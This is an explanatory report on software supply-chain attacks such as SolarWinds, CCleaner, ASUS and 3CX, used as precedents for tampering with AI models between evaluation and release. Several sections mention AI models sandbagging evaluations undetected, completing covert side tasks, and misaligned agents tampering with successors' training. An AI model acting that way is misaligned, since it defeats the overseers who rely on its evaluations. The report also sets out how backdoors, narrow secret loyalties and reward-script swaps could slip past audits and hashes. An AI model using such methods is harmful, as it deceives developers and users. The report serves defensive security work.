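# Software supply-chain compromises as precedents for tampering between review and release of AI models

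## Where tampering can enter between review and release

In a software supply-chain compromise, an attacker alters a program somewhere between its developers and its users. The victims have usually followed the standard advice and installed the official product from the official source, often with a valid signature. In some of the best-known cases, the source code was clean when reviewers read it and stayed clean, because the attacker changed the program at a later step. AI developers face a similar problem. A developer tests a model, publishes the results and then serves a model to the public. Almost everyone outside the company has to assume that these are the same model and that nobody tampered with it before the tests began.

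### From source code to an installed program

Programs begin as source code, text that one programmer writes and another can check. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for grading how trustworthy a program's source and build records are, traces the supply chain back to source code and no further. Its basic unit is the *artifact*, a fixed file or set of files that somebody releases or passes from one step to the next. An approved version of the source code and the finished program are both artifacts.

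The *build* is the automated process that turns source code and other inputs into an artifact. A build server fetches the approved source, adds packages that other people wrote (the program's dependencies), compiles everything into machine instructions and packages the result. Few people read the output. SLSA counts even a ZIP archive of source code as a built package, since some process assembled it from the repository and could have made the contents slightly different.

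Users then need a way to recognise the genuine file. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. A *digital signature* is cryptographic proof that somebody with use of a particular key approved that exact file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signature does not show where the file came from. *Provenance* is a record of who or what built an artifact, from which inputs and by which process. It is usually distributed as an *attestation*, a signed statement about an artifact. Other attestations record the result of a review. The package finally goes to a download server or a package registry, perhaps through mirrors (copies of the registry that other people run), and reaches the user's machine, which may or may not check any of this.

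SLSA's catalogue of known attacks has an entry for nearly every step. A contractor for the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap pushed a change to the source code that redirected funds to the contractor. Attackers broke into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and added two malicious changes. Attackers got into the build platform at the software company SolarWinds. Attackers also uploaded a malicious file to the location from which customers downloaded files from Codecov, which makes a tool for measuring how much of a program its tests cover.

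SLSA classifies the first pair under *source integrity*, which means that the source is what its producer intended and that nobody modified it after acceptance. SolarWinds and Codecov are failures of *build integrity*, which requires that the package be built from the correct source, following the producer's build instructions, with no changes between steps. Reviewing the source more carefully would not have helped either company's customers.

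### From training data to a running model

A language model runs on fairly ordinary code, but its behaviour depends mostly on its *weights*, numbers that no person writes. Training produces them from data, training code and configuration (settings such as how strongly each batch of data may shift the weights). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such process. The company gathered public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic text from other models, then removed duplicates and filtered the rest. It pretrained the model on that mix, then shaped it into an assistant through post-training.

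Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, and the developer saves copies along the way, called *checkpoints* (Anthropic calls them snapshots). The *evaluated checkpoint* is the one on which testers run their safety and capability tests. Anthropic states that its published results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, so a single report can contain results from more than one version.

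Before anyone uses the model, engineers also convert its weights into the format that the serving software needs. They often apply *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model costs less to run, but changes the values slightly. They then copy the files to many servers and load them onto chips. They also add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message, and safeguards that block certain requests.

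A product name does not reliably identify the model behind it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. One name can also cover several versions of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. Neither practice is sinister, but anyone who claims that the model in service is the one that passed the tests has to specify the files, instructions and safeguards they mean.

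### Why the moment of evaluation matters

A software reviewer can read the source code and find a line that sends passwords to an attacker. Nobody can read a model's few hundred billion parameters this way, so reviewers mostly give a finished checkpoint many prompts and observe what it does. Researchers also have methods for analysing a model's internals, which sometimes find backdoors that ordinary testing misses.

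Software review happens before the build, whereas testers evaluate an AI model after nearly all of its training, which is the closest equivalent to a build. If someone tampers with the model before evaluation, the released files are identical to the ones the testers examined, so detection depends on whether their tests reveal the tampering. Tampering after evaluation makes the test results irrelevant, however good the tests were, because they describe a different model from the one released.

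One well-known case of insider interference occurred early in the process. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, dismissed an intern in August 2024 who had "maliciously interfered" with its model training. Posts on Chinese social media described injected code, altered parameters and damage of up to $10 million. ByteDance called the larger claims about losses and the number of chips involved "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its commercial projects or large models. The insider and the target are confirmed, but there is no evidence that an altered model reached the public.

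Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether audits would catch subtler tampering in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme, harmful acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. They then questioned the models using five standard techniques that need no access to the weights. Auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing, even if they knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When auditors knew the name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time.

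These were small models, and each cell in that comparison rests on only 30 answers. A large developer would run far more tests and also look inside the model, but a result of zero is still discouraging. Inspecting the training data worked better. Another language model, asked to rate samples for concern, picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up about 3% of the mix, though less precisely than at higher concentrations.

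### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the fullest treatment of these attacks as a single security problem. It defines integrity as an AI system's freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish *sabotage*, which makes a model worse at its work, from *subversion*, which makes it serve the attacker. They worry less about sabotage because ordinary performance tests should reveal it. They also worry less about the mildest form of subversion, a general political slant, because evaluators can find it by asking about politics often enough.

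A *backdoor* is harder to find. It is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its author chose, such as a particular phrase or signs that the model is working on government code. Banerjee and Aarne cite a real case from 2025, in which the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails, and Pliny planted it without any access to the company.

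The far end of their scale is a forecast of a sophisticated *secret loyalty*, in which a model works for a hidden master across many kinds of situations, without a trigger, and plans how to avoid discovery. Lamerton and Roger's models are a narrower version that gives one kind of bad advice under one condition. A position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, adds that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This suggests, but does not establish, that someone trained it to do so.

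Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf. Part of that judgement soon became outdated. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, and Anthropic ranked Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks unnoticed. Both companies were measuring ability under test conditions, and neither reported a model that was secretly loyal to anyone, so the skills needed for such scheming seem to be developing before the loyalty.

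### How the attacker gets in

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route. Anyone can poison pre-training data by putting text on the public internet, though the attacker cannot be sure the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it generally requires an *insider*, a person or an AI agent with legitimate access to the systems. An insider can also study the filters and write examples to pass them.

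They calculate that a filter could remove 99.9% of poisoned text and still let through enough to plant a backdoor. Earlier experiments planted backdoors with about 250 documents, or some 287,000 tokens (word fragments). To get that much past the filter, an attacker would need a thousand times as much, 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model with 5 trillion parameters, but the experiments stopped at 13 billion.

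A finished checkpoint can also be poisoned. In *Trained to betray*, a post by Microsoft's security researchers, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as supply-chain attacks that can end with a coding agent running an attacker's commands.

*AI Integrity* seems to understate the risk of direct edits to the weights. Its examples are crude. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise causes a jump in error that stands out against the training logs. In November 2026, however, TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported that Microsoft researchers had built a backdoor by modifying a handful of dormant neurons. There is little reason to expect such a small, deliberate change to produce either of these signs.

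In a *model swap*, the attacker prepares other weights separately and puts them in place of the approved ones, without tampering with the training run. Banerjee and Aarne analyze this threat but don't document a case of it. They recommend checksums (in effect, hashes), signed checkpoints and a provenance check at each stage. Hashes suit this threat because they detect when one fixed artifact has been replaced with another. Signing stops the attacker from also replacing the list of approved hashes. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that developers periodically recheck the served model against the reference hash and require several people to authorize any deployment.

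During training there is no such reference, because the weights are supposed to change at every step. Developers could in principle record the weights, data batch and random seeds each time, but Banerjee and Aarne concede that storing all this would be a major bottleneck.

They consider nation-states the most likely attackers and rate insiders as moderately likely. They count executives as insiders, since executives can often override security controls. They also list misaligned AI agents, which might tamper with the training of their successors.

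### What a matching hash shows

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter changes a single bit in the usual encoding, and the resulting hash begins 185f8db3. The same function can be applied to a file of model weights. If the testers recorded a hash of the checkpoint they evaluated, and a server computes the same full hash from its own file a month later, the two files are identical.

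*BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models with added memory components, includes a working version of this check. The producer signs a list with the hash of every file in the checkpoint, and a program verifies the list and recomputes the hashes before loading. The program accepted the untouched checkpoint and rejected the backdoored one, flagging exactly the six blocks of weights that the attack had changed. According to the study, the check does not catch a model that was already malicious when the producer signed it, a compromised signing or build system, or any change made after the check.

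A hash mismatch does not always mean tampering, because quantization also changes a model's hash. A developer who tests one file and serves a quantized version therefore needs another record connecting the two. Even identical files can behave differently. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes identical weights that stayed harmless on one type of chip and ran a command on another.

The hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, which an xAI employee changed in May 2025. The company's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games. xAI blamed an unauthorized change that had bypassed its code review, and promised to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review (Newsday, 2025).

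For any such case, a reviewer should ask what was altered, when it was altered relative to the review, who did it and with what access, which checks the altered system passed or would have passed, and what exposed the change. In the Grok case, an employee bypassed review and changed the live product's instructions at 3:15 on a Wednesday morning. Nothing in xAI's account suggests a change to the weights, so the altered system would have passed any comparison of weight hashes. Users noticed within a day because the change was so clumsy that Grok raised an unrelated subject under a photograph from a dog show.

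## SolarWinds: source code replaced while the product was being compiled

According to Krebs on Security (2021), many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US government used Orion, a network-monitoring product from the Texas company SolarWinds. Intruders planted a backdoor in Orion by replacing one source code file on a build server while the compiler was running, then restoring the original. Unlike the clumsy change to Grok, the backdoor went unrecognised for more than eight months.

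### From first access to discovery

In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By August, Merrigan and Phillips (2021), lawyers answering senators' questions for the company, put the first known unauthorized access in January 2019. Too little data survived from that period to rule out an earlier date. Nobody established how the intruders got in, but investigators thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing and stolen credentials.

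According to SolarWinds, the intruders studied the company's development systems and email for at least nine months. They then added harmless code to Orion during the build to test whether such a change would reach the finished product. The code appeared in the October 2019 release.

SUNSPOT, the program they used for the real attack, carries a timestamp of 20 February 2020. Between March and June, SolarWinds released three versions of Orion containing SUNBURST, the backdoor that SUNSPOT inserted. The intruders removed SUNBURST from the company's systems in June, but customers kept running the versions they had already installed. In December the security company FireEye found the backdoor in its own copy of Orion.

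Published figures for the damage vary, partly because people counted different things. SolarWinds' records showed that up to 18,000 customers downloaded the update, but some never installed it, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), Anne Neuberger, who led the government's response, said the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Using a sample of records showing which servers had contacted the intruders, SolarWinds later estimated that fewer than 100 of its customers had been hacked through SUNBURST. The company had an interest in a low number, but on either count the intruders exploited under 1% of the organisations that downloaded the update. Neuberger described them as likely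 Russian, and FireEye later attributed the campaign to the hacking group APT29.

SUNBURST's design let them be this selective. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains that the backdoor did nothing until its file was 12 to 14 days old. It then checked for security and analysis tools and looked up an internet address that encoded the name of the victim's network. The operators could use their reply to activate the backdoor or shut it down. A customer who tested the update in a laboratory for a week would probably have seen a normal product.

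### How SUNSPOT worked

The main technical account is *SUNSPOT*, a report by CrowdStrike, a security company that SolarWinds brought in to investigate. The SUNSPOT malware started whenever the build server did, under a name that resembled a Windows component. Once a second, it searched the running programs for MsBuild, the Microsoft tool that manages compilation. When it found MsBuild running, it checked whether the command that had launched it pointed to Orion's source code. It did not alter other builds, and investigators have not found SUNBURST in any of SolarWinds' 70 or so other products.

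If the server was building Orion, SUNSPOT replaced the source file InventoryManager.cs only if two hashes matched. The first check confirmed that the file was the version the attackers had prepared for, and the second that their replacement had decrypted correctly. If SolarWinds' developers had edited the file in the meantime, the replacement might not have fitted the rest of the program, and a failed build would have led someone to investigate.

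SUNSPOT then saved a copy of the original file and moved the replacement into its place. The compiler compiled the altered file along with the rest of Orion. When MsBuild exited, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted the backup.

The attackers took other precautions to keep developers from noticing the change. Their added lines might have triggered compiler warnings, so they surrounded them with standard instructions that turn warnings off and on again. They also built in a way to stop SUNSPOT remotely while letting it finish any replacement in progress, because killing it halfway could have left altered source code on the server.

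Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Experimenting With New Software Build System* describes the modification as happening in memory, within a few milliseconds. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, however, the altered file stayed on the server's disk until the compiler had finished, although the swap itself may have been very quick. Another program could have hashed the file during that time and found that it did not match the repository, which holds the official source code and its history. As far as the published accounts show, only SUNSPOT checked the file's hash during those builds.

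### Why the usual checks missed it

The attackers modified source code only in a temporary copy on the build server. SolarWinds found that they had never changed the repository. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, slightly oversimplified this when he told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that the attackers had modified the build process and left the source code alone.

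Code review could not have caught this change, because reviewers read changes as they enter the repository and this one never did. An auditor who later inspected the repository would have found only the developers' own work, and one who opened InventoryManager.cs on the build server after the build would have found the original file.

Build logs typically record which steps ran, what warnings and errors the compiler produced, and whether the build succeeded, but they don't usually record the contents of every file the compiler opened. Because the warnings were suppressed and the build succeeded, the log of a compromised build contained nothing unusual.

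SolarWinds signed the backdoored component on 24 March 2020, after compilation. The signature was genuine and would have revealed any later change to the file, but the backdoor was already there, so SolarWinds signed it along with everything else. Ramakrishna (2021), who became chief executive that January, after the discovery, conceded in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* that code-signing practices had "proven to be inadequate".

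Product certification would probably have missed the backdoor too. SolarWinds had not submitted the three affected versions for certification under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, although earlier versions had passed. When senators asked whether such testing would have found SUNBURST, Merrigan and Phillips replied that the company did not think so, because the level of evaluation SolarWinds used did not involve deep penetration testing.

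### How FireEye found it

Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, traces the discovery to an alert in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye's staff checked and learned that the employee had not registered it.

Around 100 people worked on the investigation. When they ran out of other leads, they took Orion apart because the earliest trace of the intruders was on a server running it. The work involved 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and more than a million lines of assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions). Mandia told the Senate committee that the software was "the last place you'd look". FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

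SolarWinds later identified two customer complaints from before SUNBURST was discovered that might have been related to it. SolarWinds had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause.

This discovery offers little reassurance because it came partly by chance, and no check on the build process contributed to it. The intruders happened to steal from a company that investigates break-ins, and their activity on its network exposed them.

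### Building the product more than once

SolarWinds redesigned its build process on the assumption that an attacker might already be inside its systems. *Secure by Design*, a 2023 SolarWinds document that maps the company's practices onto federal software-security requirements, gives the fullest description. A "standard" environment builds the product and passes the same job to a "validation" environment, which has no internet connection and repeats the build. The third environment is called "security". SolarWinds compares results across environments before release and says that no single person has access to all three.

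The company also creates a new build environment for each build and destroys it afterward. SUNSPOT relied on a server that persisted across restarts, so it could not survive in the same way here, but an attacker could still tamper with the template used to create the environments. Each build step signs its output, and the next step stops if it cannot verify the signature. Logs go to storage outside the build environment, where nobody is supposed to be able to edit them.

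Comparing two builds is useful only if untampered builds match. They usually don't, because compilers and packaging tools write timestamps and other incidental details into their output. SolarWinds removes these details from most artifacts. It could not do so for the Windows installers that customers receive, so it records each installer's hash and separately compares the components inside. An unexplained difference in the outer installer is therefore harder to interpret than one in a component.

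This scheme would have caught SUNSPOT as the attackers used it. If SUNSPOT had been running only in the standard environment, the standard build would have contained SUNBURST and the validation build would not have. SolarWinds could have seen that the two builds differed without knowing anything about the malware.

It is less clear how many builds an attacker would have to corrupt. SolarWinds' security chief, Tim Brown, describes three parallel build pipelines in PortSwigger's *Security chief counts new build system and greater intel sharing*. SolarWinds' own announcement of the system says that the security environment scans and checks the product, and doesn't mention a third build. If the announcement is right, an attacker has to corrupt two builds rather than three.

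Dark Reading reported that under such a system an attacker would have to succeed three times, "identically". Getting identical results is easier than it sounds, because SUNSPOT carried a fixed replacement file and checked its hash before using it. Copies of SUNSPOT in every environment would have given each compiler the same altered source code, and SolarWinds' repeatable build process would have turned it into matching backdoored programs that passed the comparison.

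The main obstacle to tampering is getting into every environment. Brown argues that tampering would now require several people to collude. That reasonably addresses the risk of one dishonest employee, but an outsider who steals several people's credentials does not need their cooperation. Mandia says these intruders went for keys and login tokens as soon as they got into a victim's network.

An attacker might also alter something the separate environments share. The validation environment repeats the job it receives from the standard one, so if that job names the wrong source code or includes a malicious package, both builds will contain the same problem. An attacker could also target the program that compares the results, or the signing step after it. SolarWinds tries to cover some of this with checks that don't rely on the comparison. It requires colleagues to review changes to the build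 steps, and it approves outside packages before use.

Customers still have to trust SolarWinds about all of this, since the company runs every environment itself. The Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* suggested that independent organisations could verify builds of closed-source software, as auditors check accounts. Independent verification would matter more at an AI developer if the suspected insider were an executive, because several environments under one management offer little protection against someone who can order changes to them all.

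### The same method in a training job

Every training job reads data, code and configuration. Reinforcement learning also uses a *reward script*, a program that scores the model's answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so anyone who changes the reward script can change what the model learns without editing its weights directly.

Suppose that reviewers approve a reward script and the developer launches a job to train a model with it. A hidden program on the training machine waits for the job to start, then substitutes a script that gives high scores to one narrow kind of bad answer. Once the job has loaded the substitute into memory, the program restores the approved version. Afterward, the repository and the machine's disk both contain the approved script, and the job's record names the correct version. The developer hashes and signs the checkpoint, and both the hash and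 the signature are valid, but the model was trained with a script that no reviewer saw.

This example is hypothetical, but FireEye found that the same intruders also used the technique beyond compilation, inside their victims' networks. They replaced a legitimate utility with their own program, ran it and then restored the original. They also edited scheduled tasks to launch their tools, then returned the tasks to their original settings.

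In some respects a training job is an easier target than Orion was. A compiler rejects a file with a single misplaced bracket, which is why the attackers were careful about hashes in SUNSPOT, but a training job will run without error on a few hundred altered documents. It may also run for weeks, reading different data files over that time, so an attacker could change each file shortly before the job reads it. Large jobs often restart after hardware failures and reload their code and configuration, which gives an attacker who missed the first start another chance. An insider may already know these details, whereas the SolarWinds intruders spent months on reconnaissance.

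Engineers who watch the training curves would probably still notice crude changes, such as a reward script that inflated every score or a change to how strongly each batch of data shifts the weights. They might not notice a reward script that added a bonus to only one answer in ten thousand.

SolarWinds' remedy of building in separate environments and comparing the results is also much harder to apply to model training. A second training run costs about as much as the first, and two untampered runs of a large model usually end with slightly different weights. Data preparation is closer to an ordinary build, so a developer could filter and convert the raw text in two separate environments and compare the files before training begins. This would catch tampering with that step if it affected only one environment, but it would not catch a file swapped later, while the training job is reading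 it.

To detect a replaced input file, the developer needs to hash the inputs at the right time. A check before the job starts leaves a gap in which somebody can replace the file. A second check at the end would not have caught SUNSPOT, which had restored the original by then. The job should load each file into memory, hash that copy, compare the result with an approved list and then use the same copy rather than reading the disk again. The hash will not match if somebody swapped the file before it was loaded, and the job will not read a replacement made afterwards.

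This check would stop SUNSPOT as CrowdStrike describes it, but an attacker who knew about the check would target the program that performs it. SUNSPOT had already given itself the privileges to read other programs' memory, and those privileges generally allow writing to it too. Malware with that access could change the data after it was hashed or make the check report success, so a job's record of what it read is unreliable if the machine it runs on is compromised.

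Some of the protection therefore has to be out of reach of an attacker on that machine. The simplest measure is to keep approved inputs on storage that training machines can read but not change. Monitoring also helps. FireEye advised defenders to look for files being deleted, created, executed, deleted and created again within a short time. A training cluster could use a stricter rule and flag any change to approved inputs during a job, since they have no good reason to change. *Securing Build Pipelines*, guidance from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, recommends monitoring the processes on build machines and producing attestations of what they did. Those records would need to be sent off the machine before an intruder could edit them.

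*Attestable builds* (2025) goes further and runs the build using a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's administrator. The hardware can then certify that an artifact came from a particular snapshot of the source code. The system is meant for compiling software, and extending this guarantee to a training run on thousands of chips would take much more engineering.

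SolarWinds is good evidence that the files a job reads can differ from those recorded in the repository. It is therefore worth an AI developer's effort to record what the job read, but that record only shows that the inputs matched the approved list. An insider who can add files to that list doesn't need a tool like SUNSPOT, because every hash will match once they get the altered reward script approved, perhaps inside a large and tedious update.

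## CCleaner, ASUS and 3CX: malicious updates with valid signatures

SolarWinds signed its own backdoored updates because the intruders had altered them before signing. Users of three other popular programs also received malware with a valid signature from the vendor: the Windows clean-up tool CCleaner (2017), the updater that ASUS preinstalls on its computers (2018), and the telephone software 3CX (2023). The attackers did not all obtain the signatures in the same way, so a defence that would have stopped one attack might not have stopped another.

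### What a valid signature proves

To sign its products, a software company first generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to a certificate authority, which checks the company's identity and issues a certificate linking the public key to the company's name. For each release, a signing tool computes the file's hash and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature. The tool attaches the signature and the certificate to the file, often with a timestamp from an outside service.

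The user's computer then recomputes the hash from the file it received and runs Verify(public key, H(file), signature), where H is the hash function. In practice, this succeeds only if someone signed that exact hash with the matching private key. The computer also checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate and that nobody has revoked it.

A valid signature therefore shows only that a particular key signed a particular file, which was true of the malicious updates in all three cases. It does not show who was using the key, where the file came from or whether anyone had examined it.

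A signature also doesn't protect every byte of a Windows program. It cannot cover the part of the file that holds the signature itself, so Windows leaves that part out of the hash. Microsoft (2013) described a developer who stored download addresses there so that they could sign once and produce several different installers. Somebody else used this to make a malicious version that still passed the signature check.

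The 3CX attackers used the same gap ten years later. One of the two libraries (files of shared code) they altered still appeared to have a valid Microsoft signature, SC Magazine reported. Microsoft had signed the bytes that Windows checked, and the attackers put their payload in bytes that Windows didn't check. Windows has a stricter check, but Microsoft leaves it off by default, according to a notice that Rapid7 reproduces.

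### How the attackers got their signatures

Of the three attacks, CCleaner's was the most like SolarWinds. When the antivirus company Avast bought CCleaner's maker, Piriform, in July 2017, intruders had already been in Piriform's network for four months. Avast's *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation reveal that attackers entered the Piriform* (2018) traces the break-in to 5 a.m. on 11 March, when the intruders logged in to a developer's unattended computer through TeamViewer, a remote-control program, with the right password on the first attempt. Avast speculated that the password had leaked from another service where the developer had also used it. The intruders later installed a backdoor called ShadowPad on four Piriform computers, including a build server, and the first malicious build of CCleaner appeared on 2 August.

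Cisco Talos (2017), the security research group that reported the malware to Avast, found a compiler file path in the malicious program. The path and the valid signature suggested that someone had inserted the malware in Piriform's development or build environment. Talos thought an outsider was likely but did not rule out an insider, and Avast's later findings point strongly to an outsider. Piriform's signing step probably worked as intended, but the file it signed was already malicious. However, nobody has published an account of the alteration as detailed as the one for SolarWinds.

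At ASUS, the attackers seem to have bypassed the build. The security company Kaspersky (2019), which discovered the campaign and named it ShadowHammer, found that they had taken a genuine, compiled ASUS updater from March 2015 and overwritten parts of it with malicious code without changing its size. This would have broken the original signature, so they signed the altered file with ASUS certificates. ASUS's official update servers then delivered it to users. Kaspersky could not establish how the attackers got in.

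ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of its Live Update releases since the beginning of 2018. All of them were clean and were signed with different certificates from the malicious files. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had either copied the signing credentials or abused a computer on ASUS's network that had them installed, but the evidence does not show which.

The 3CX attack began with X_TRADER, a program for professional futures traders that its maker, Trading Technologies, retired in April 2020. In November 2021, North Korean hackers signed a malicious version with Trading Technologies' certificate, according to *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* in journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day. That version stayed on the company's website until August 2022, and at some point a 3CX employee installed it on a personal computer.

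3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* reports that the malware gave the attackers full control of the employee's computer. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, believes they used it to steal the employee's work credentials. Two days after infecting the computer, the attackers logged in to 3CX's network, where they collected more credentials and eventually reached the build environments for both Windows and macOS. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that these included the two servers 3CX used to compile and sign its program.

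Mandiant said it had never before found concrete evidence of one software supply-chain attack leading to another. Trading Technologies objected to that description because it had never supplied 3CX with anything and had no idea why anyone there would want X_TRADER. That is a fair point, but the lack of a commercial relationship also made the risk hard to foresee. X_TRADER was never part of 3CX's product, so a complete list of 3CX's suppliers and software components would not have included it. Trading Technologies confirmed only 97 downloads of the malicious version, one of which gave the attackers a route into 3CX, a company with more than 600,000 customers.

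### Matching the defence to the failure

An attacker who has copied a private key can sign files on any computer, and the owner will have no record of it. The best protection is to keep the key in a hardware device that produces signatures but never releases the key. ShadowHammer offers some support for this. The genuine ASUS files that Kaspersky examined used a type of certificate that requires such a device, and Kaspersky believed the attackers had used two other certificates because they could not get access to one.

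If a signing key may have leaked, the vendor can revoke its certificate so that computers stop trusting it. This is disruptive if the vendor used one key for many products. The two ASUS certificates had also signed at least 3,000 legitimate files, and ASUS was still signing new software with one of them a month after Kaspersky's warning. Avast acted faster in 2019, when another intruder breached its network. It found no tampering in past CCleaner releases but re-signed a clean update and revoked the old certificate as a precaution, according to Graham Cluley's *Avast fends off hacker who breached its internal network in copycat CCleaner*.

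Keeping the key in hardware protects much less against someone who can send files to the signing service, since they can get a signature without seeing the key. The vendor has to control the requests instead. It can require a second person's approval and accept only files from the expected build. It can also log every signature somewhere the requester cannot edit, then compare the log with its list of releases. Nobody has established whether the X_TRADER attackers used Trading Technologies' own signing system. If they did, this comparison should have easily exposed them, because the company had no reason to sign a new version 19 months after retiring the product.

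None of this helps if the vendor unknowingly signs an altered file. The log looks normal because the right employees requested a signature for the right product on the planned date. Before signing, the vendor needs to check that the file came from the reviewed source code, for example by comparing it with a second build. Provenance does not remove the problem, because malicious packages can also have valid provenance.

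Kaspersky recommended that vendors also scan their software for injected malware after signing it. Scanning takes little enough effort to be worth doing, but when Talos published its findings on CCleaner, only one of 64 antivirus engines detected the malicious file.

### A few targets among many recipients

In all three attacks, the attackers had little interest in most of the people who received the malware. The figures below come from Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017), Talos, Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) and its longer report, Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* (2023), and the security companies Huntress (2023), Zscaler (2023) and CrowdStrike (2023).

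| Program | Recipients | Known targets | Release to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner | About 2.27 million | 40 computers | 15 August to 13 September 2017 |
| ASUS Live Update | Over 57,000 confirmed, possibly over a million | Over 600 network adapters | June 2018 to 29 January 2019 |
| 3CX | Total unknown; one security company sent 2,783 incident reports | Fewer than ten computers in one company's data | By February 2023 to late March 2023 |

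The CCleaner malware waited ten minutes, stopped if the user was not an administrator, and otherwise sent a description of the computer to the attackers' server. More than 1.6 million computers contacted that server. It sent the next stage of the malware to 40 of them, all at technology and telecommunications companies.

The ASUS malware checked whether each infected computer was a target by using MAC addresses, the numbers that identify network adapters. It ran this check on the computer, hashing each adapter's address and comparing the result with a built-in list. If it found a match, it downloaded the next stage. Otherwise it wrote a small file containing some dates and did nothing more.

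Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch an attack aimed at so few computers. If a tester had installed the malicious CCleaner on 1,000 computers chosen at random from its users, the chance of including even one of the 40 targets would have been under 2%. An even chance would have required about 39,000 computers. A real test laboratory would probably do worse, because its computers don't belong to the companies the attackers are targeting. Delays also make testing harder. Huntress found that the 3CX malware waited seven days before contacting outside servers, while MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) describes a random delay of one to four weeks.

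Outsiders discovered all three attacks, mostly because the malware did something suspicious on computers that were not targets. Talos was testing a new detection tool with customers when the tool flagged the CCleaner installer, and another security company, Morphisec, found the malware separately. SentinelOne's security software began blocking the 3CX program on 22 March, a week before CrowdStrike's public warning (SentinelOne, 2023). According to Huntress, people were at first unsure whether such alerts were real, because the program was legitimate and had a valid signature.

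ShadowHammer lasted longest, perhaps because its malware did so little on computers it wasn't targeting. As early as June 2018, some users noticed that a "critical" ASUS update had appeared without a name or version number. One of them sent a file to a malware-scanning service, but the file was apparently the genuine updater rather than the update it had received.

### A model that misbehaves for one customer

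An attacker could use a language model to target people just as narrowly, for example by training it to write insecure code only for one company's engineers. A model usually has no access to a MAC address, so the trigger has to be in the text it receives. A deployed assistant may receive the user's name, employer and files, whereas evaluators often use invented people and companies.

If the trigger appears in one real conversation in a million, 100,000 test conversations that perfectly imitate real use have about a 10% chance of including it. Even if it did appear, the evaluator would still have to notice that the answer was bad. The auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment faced a similar problem, finding nothing unless they knew the politician's name.

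Kaspersky's analysts could take the ASUS program apart, extract the hashed addresses and recover all of the 600 or more originals by guessing, but a model's weights contain no such list. Monitoring the model in use is more likely than testing to encounter the trigger. However, CCleaner and 3CX contacted unfamiliar servers, which security software can recognise, while slightly insecure code written by the model for one customer would look much more like an ordinary mistake.

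### What to sign when releasing a model

If an AI developer's release team signs a checkpoint, anyone with the public key can confirm that the team's key signed those exact weights. The signature would not show whether anyone had tested the weights or had swapped them in just before signing.

To connect the signature to the tests, the evaluators should hash the checkpoint they load for testing and sign a statement that lists the hash, the tests and the results. Before deployment, the release system can hash the candidate checkpoint and stop if the hashes differ. For a quantized model, the system also needs the record linking it to the tested checkpoint.

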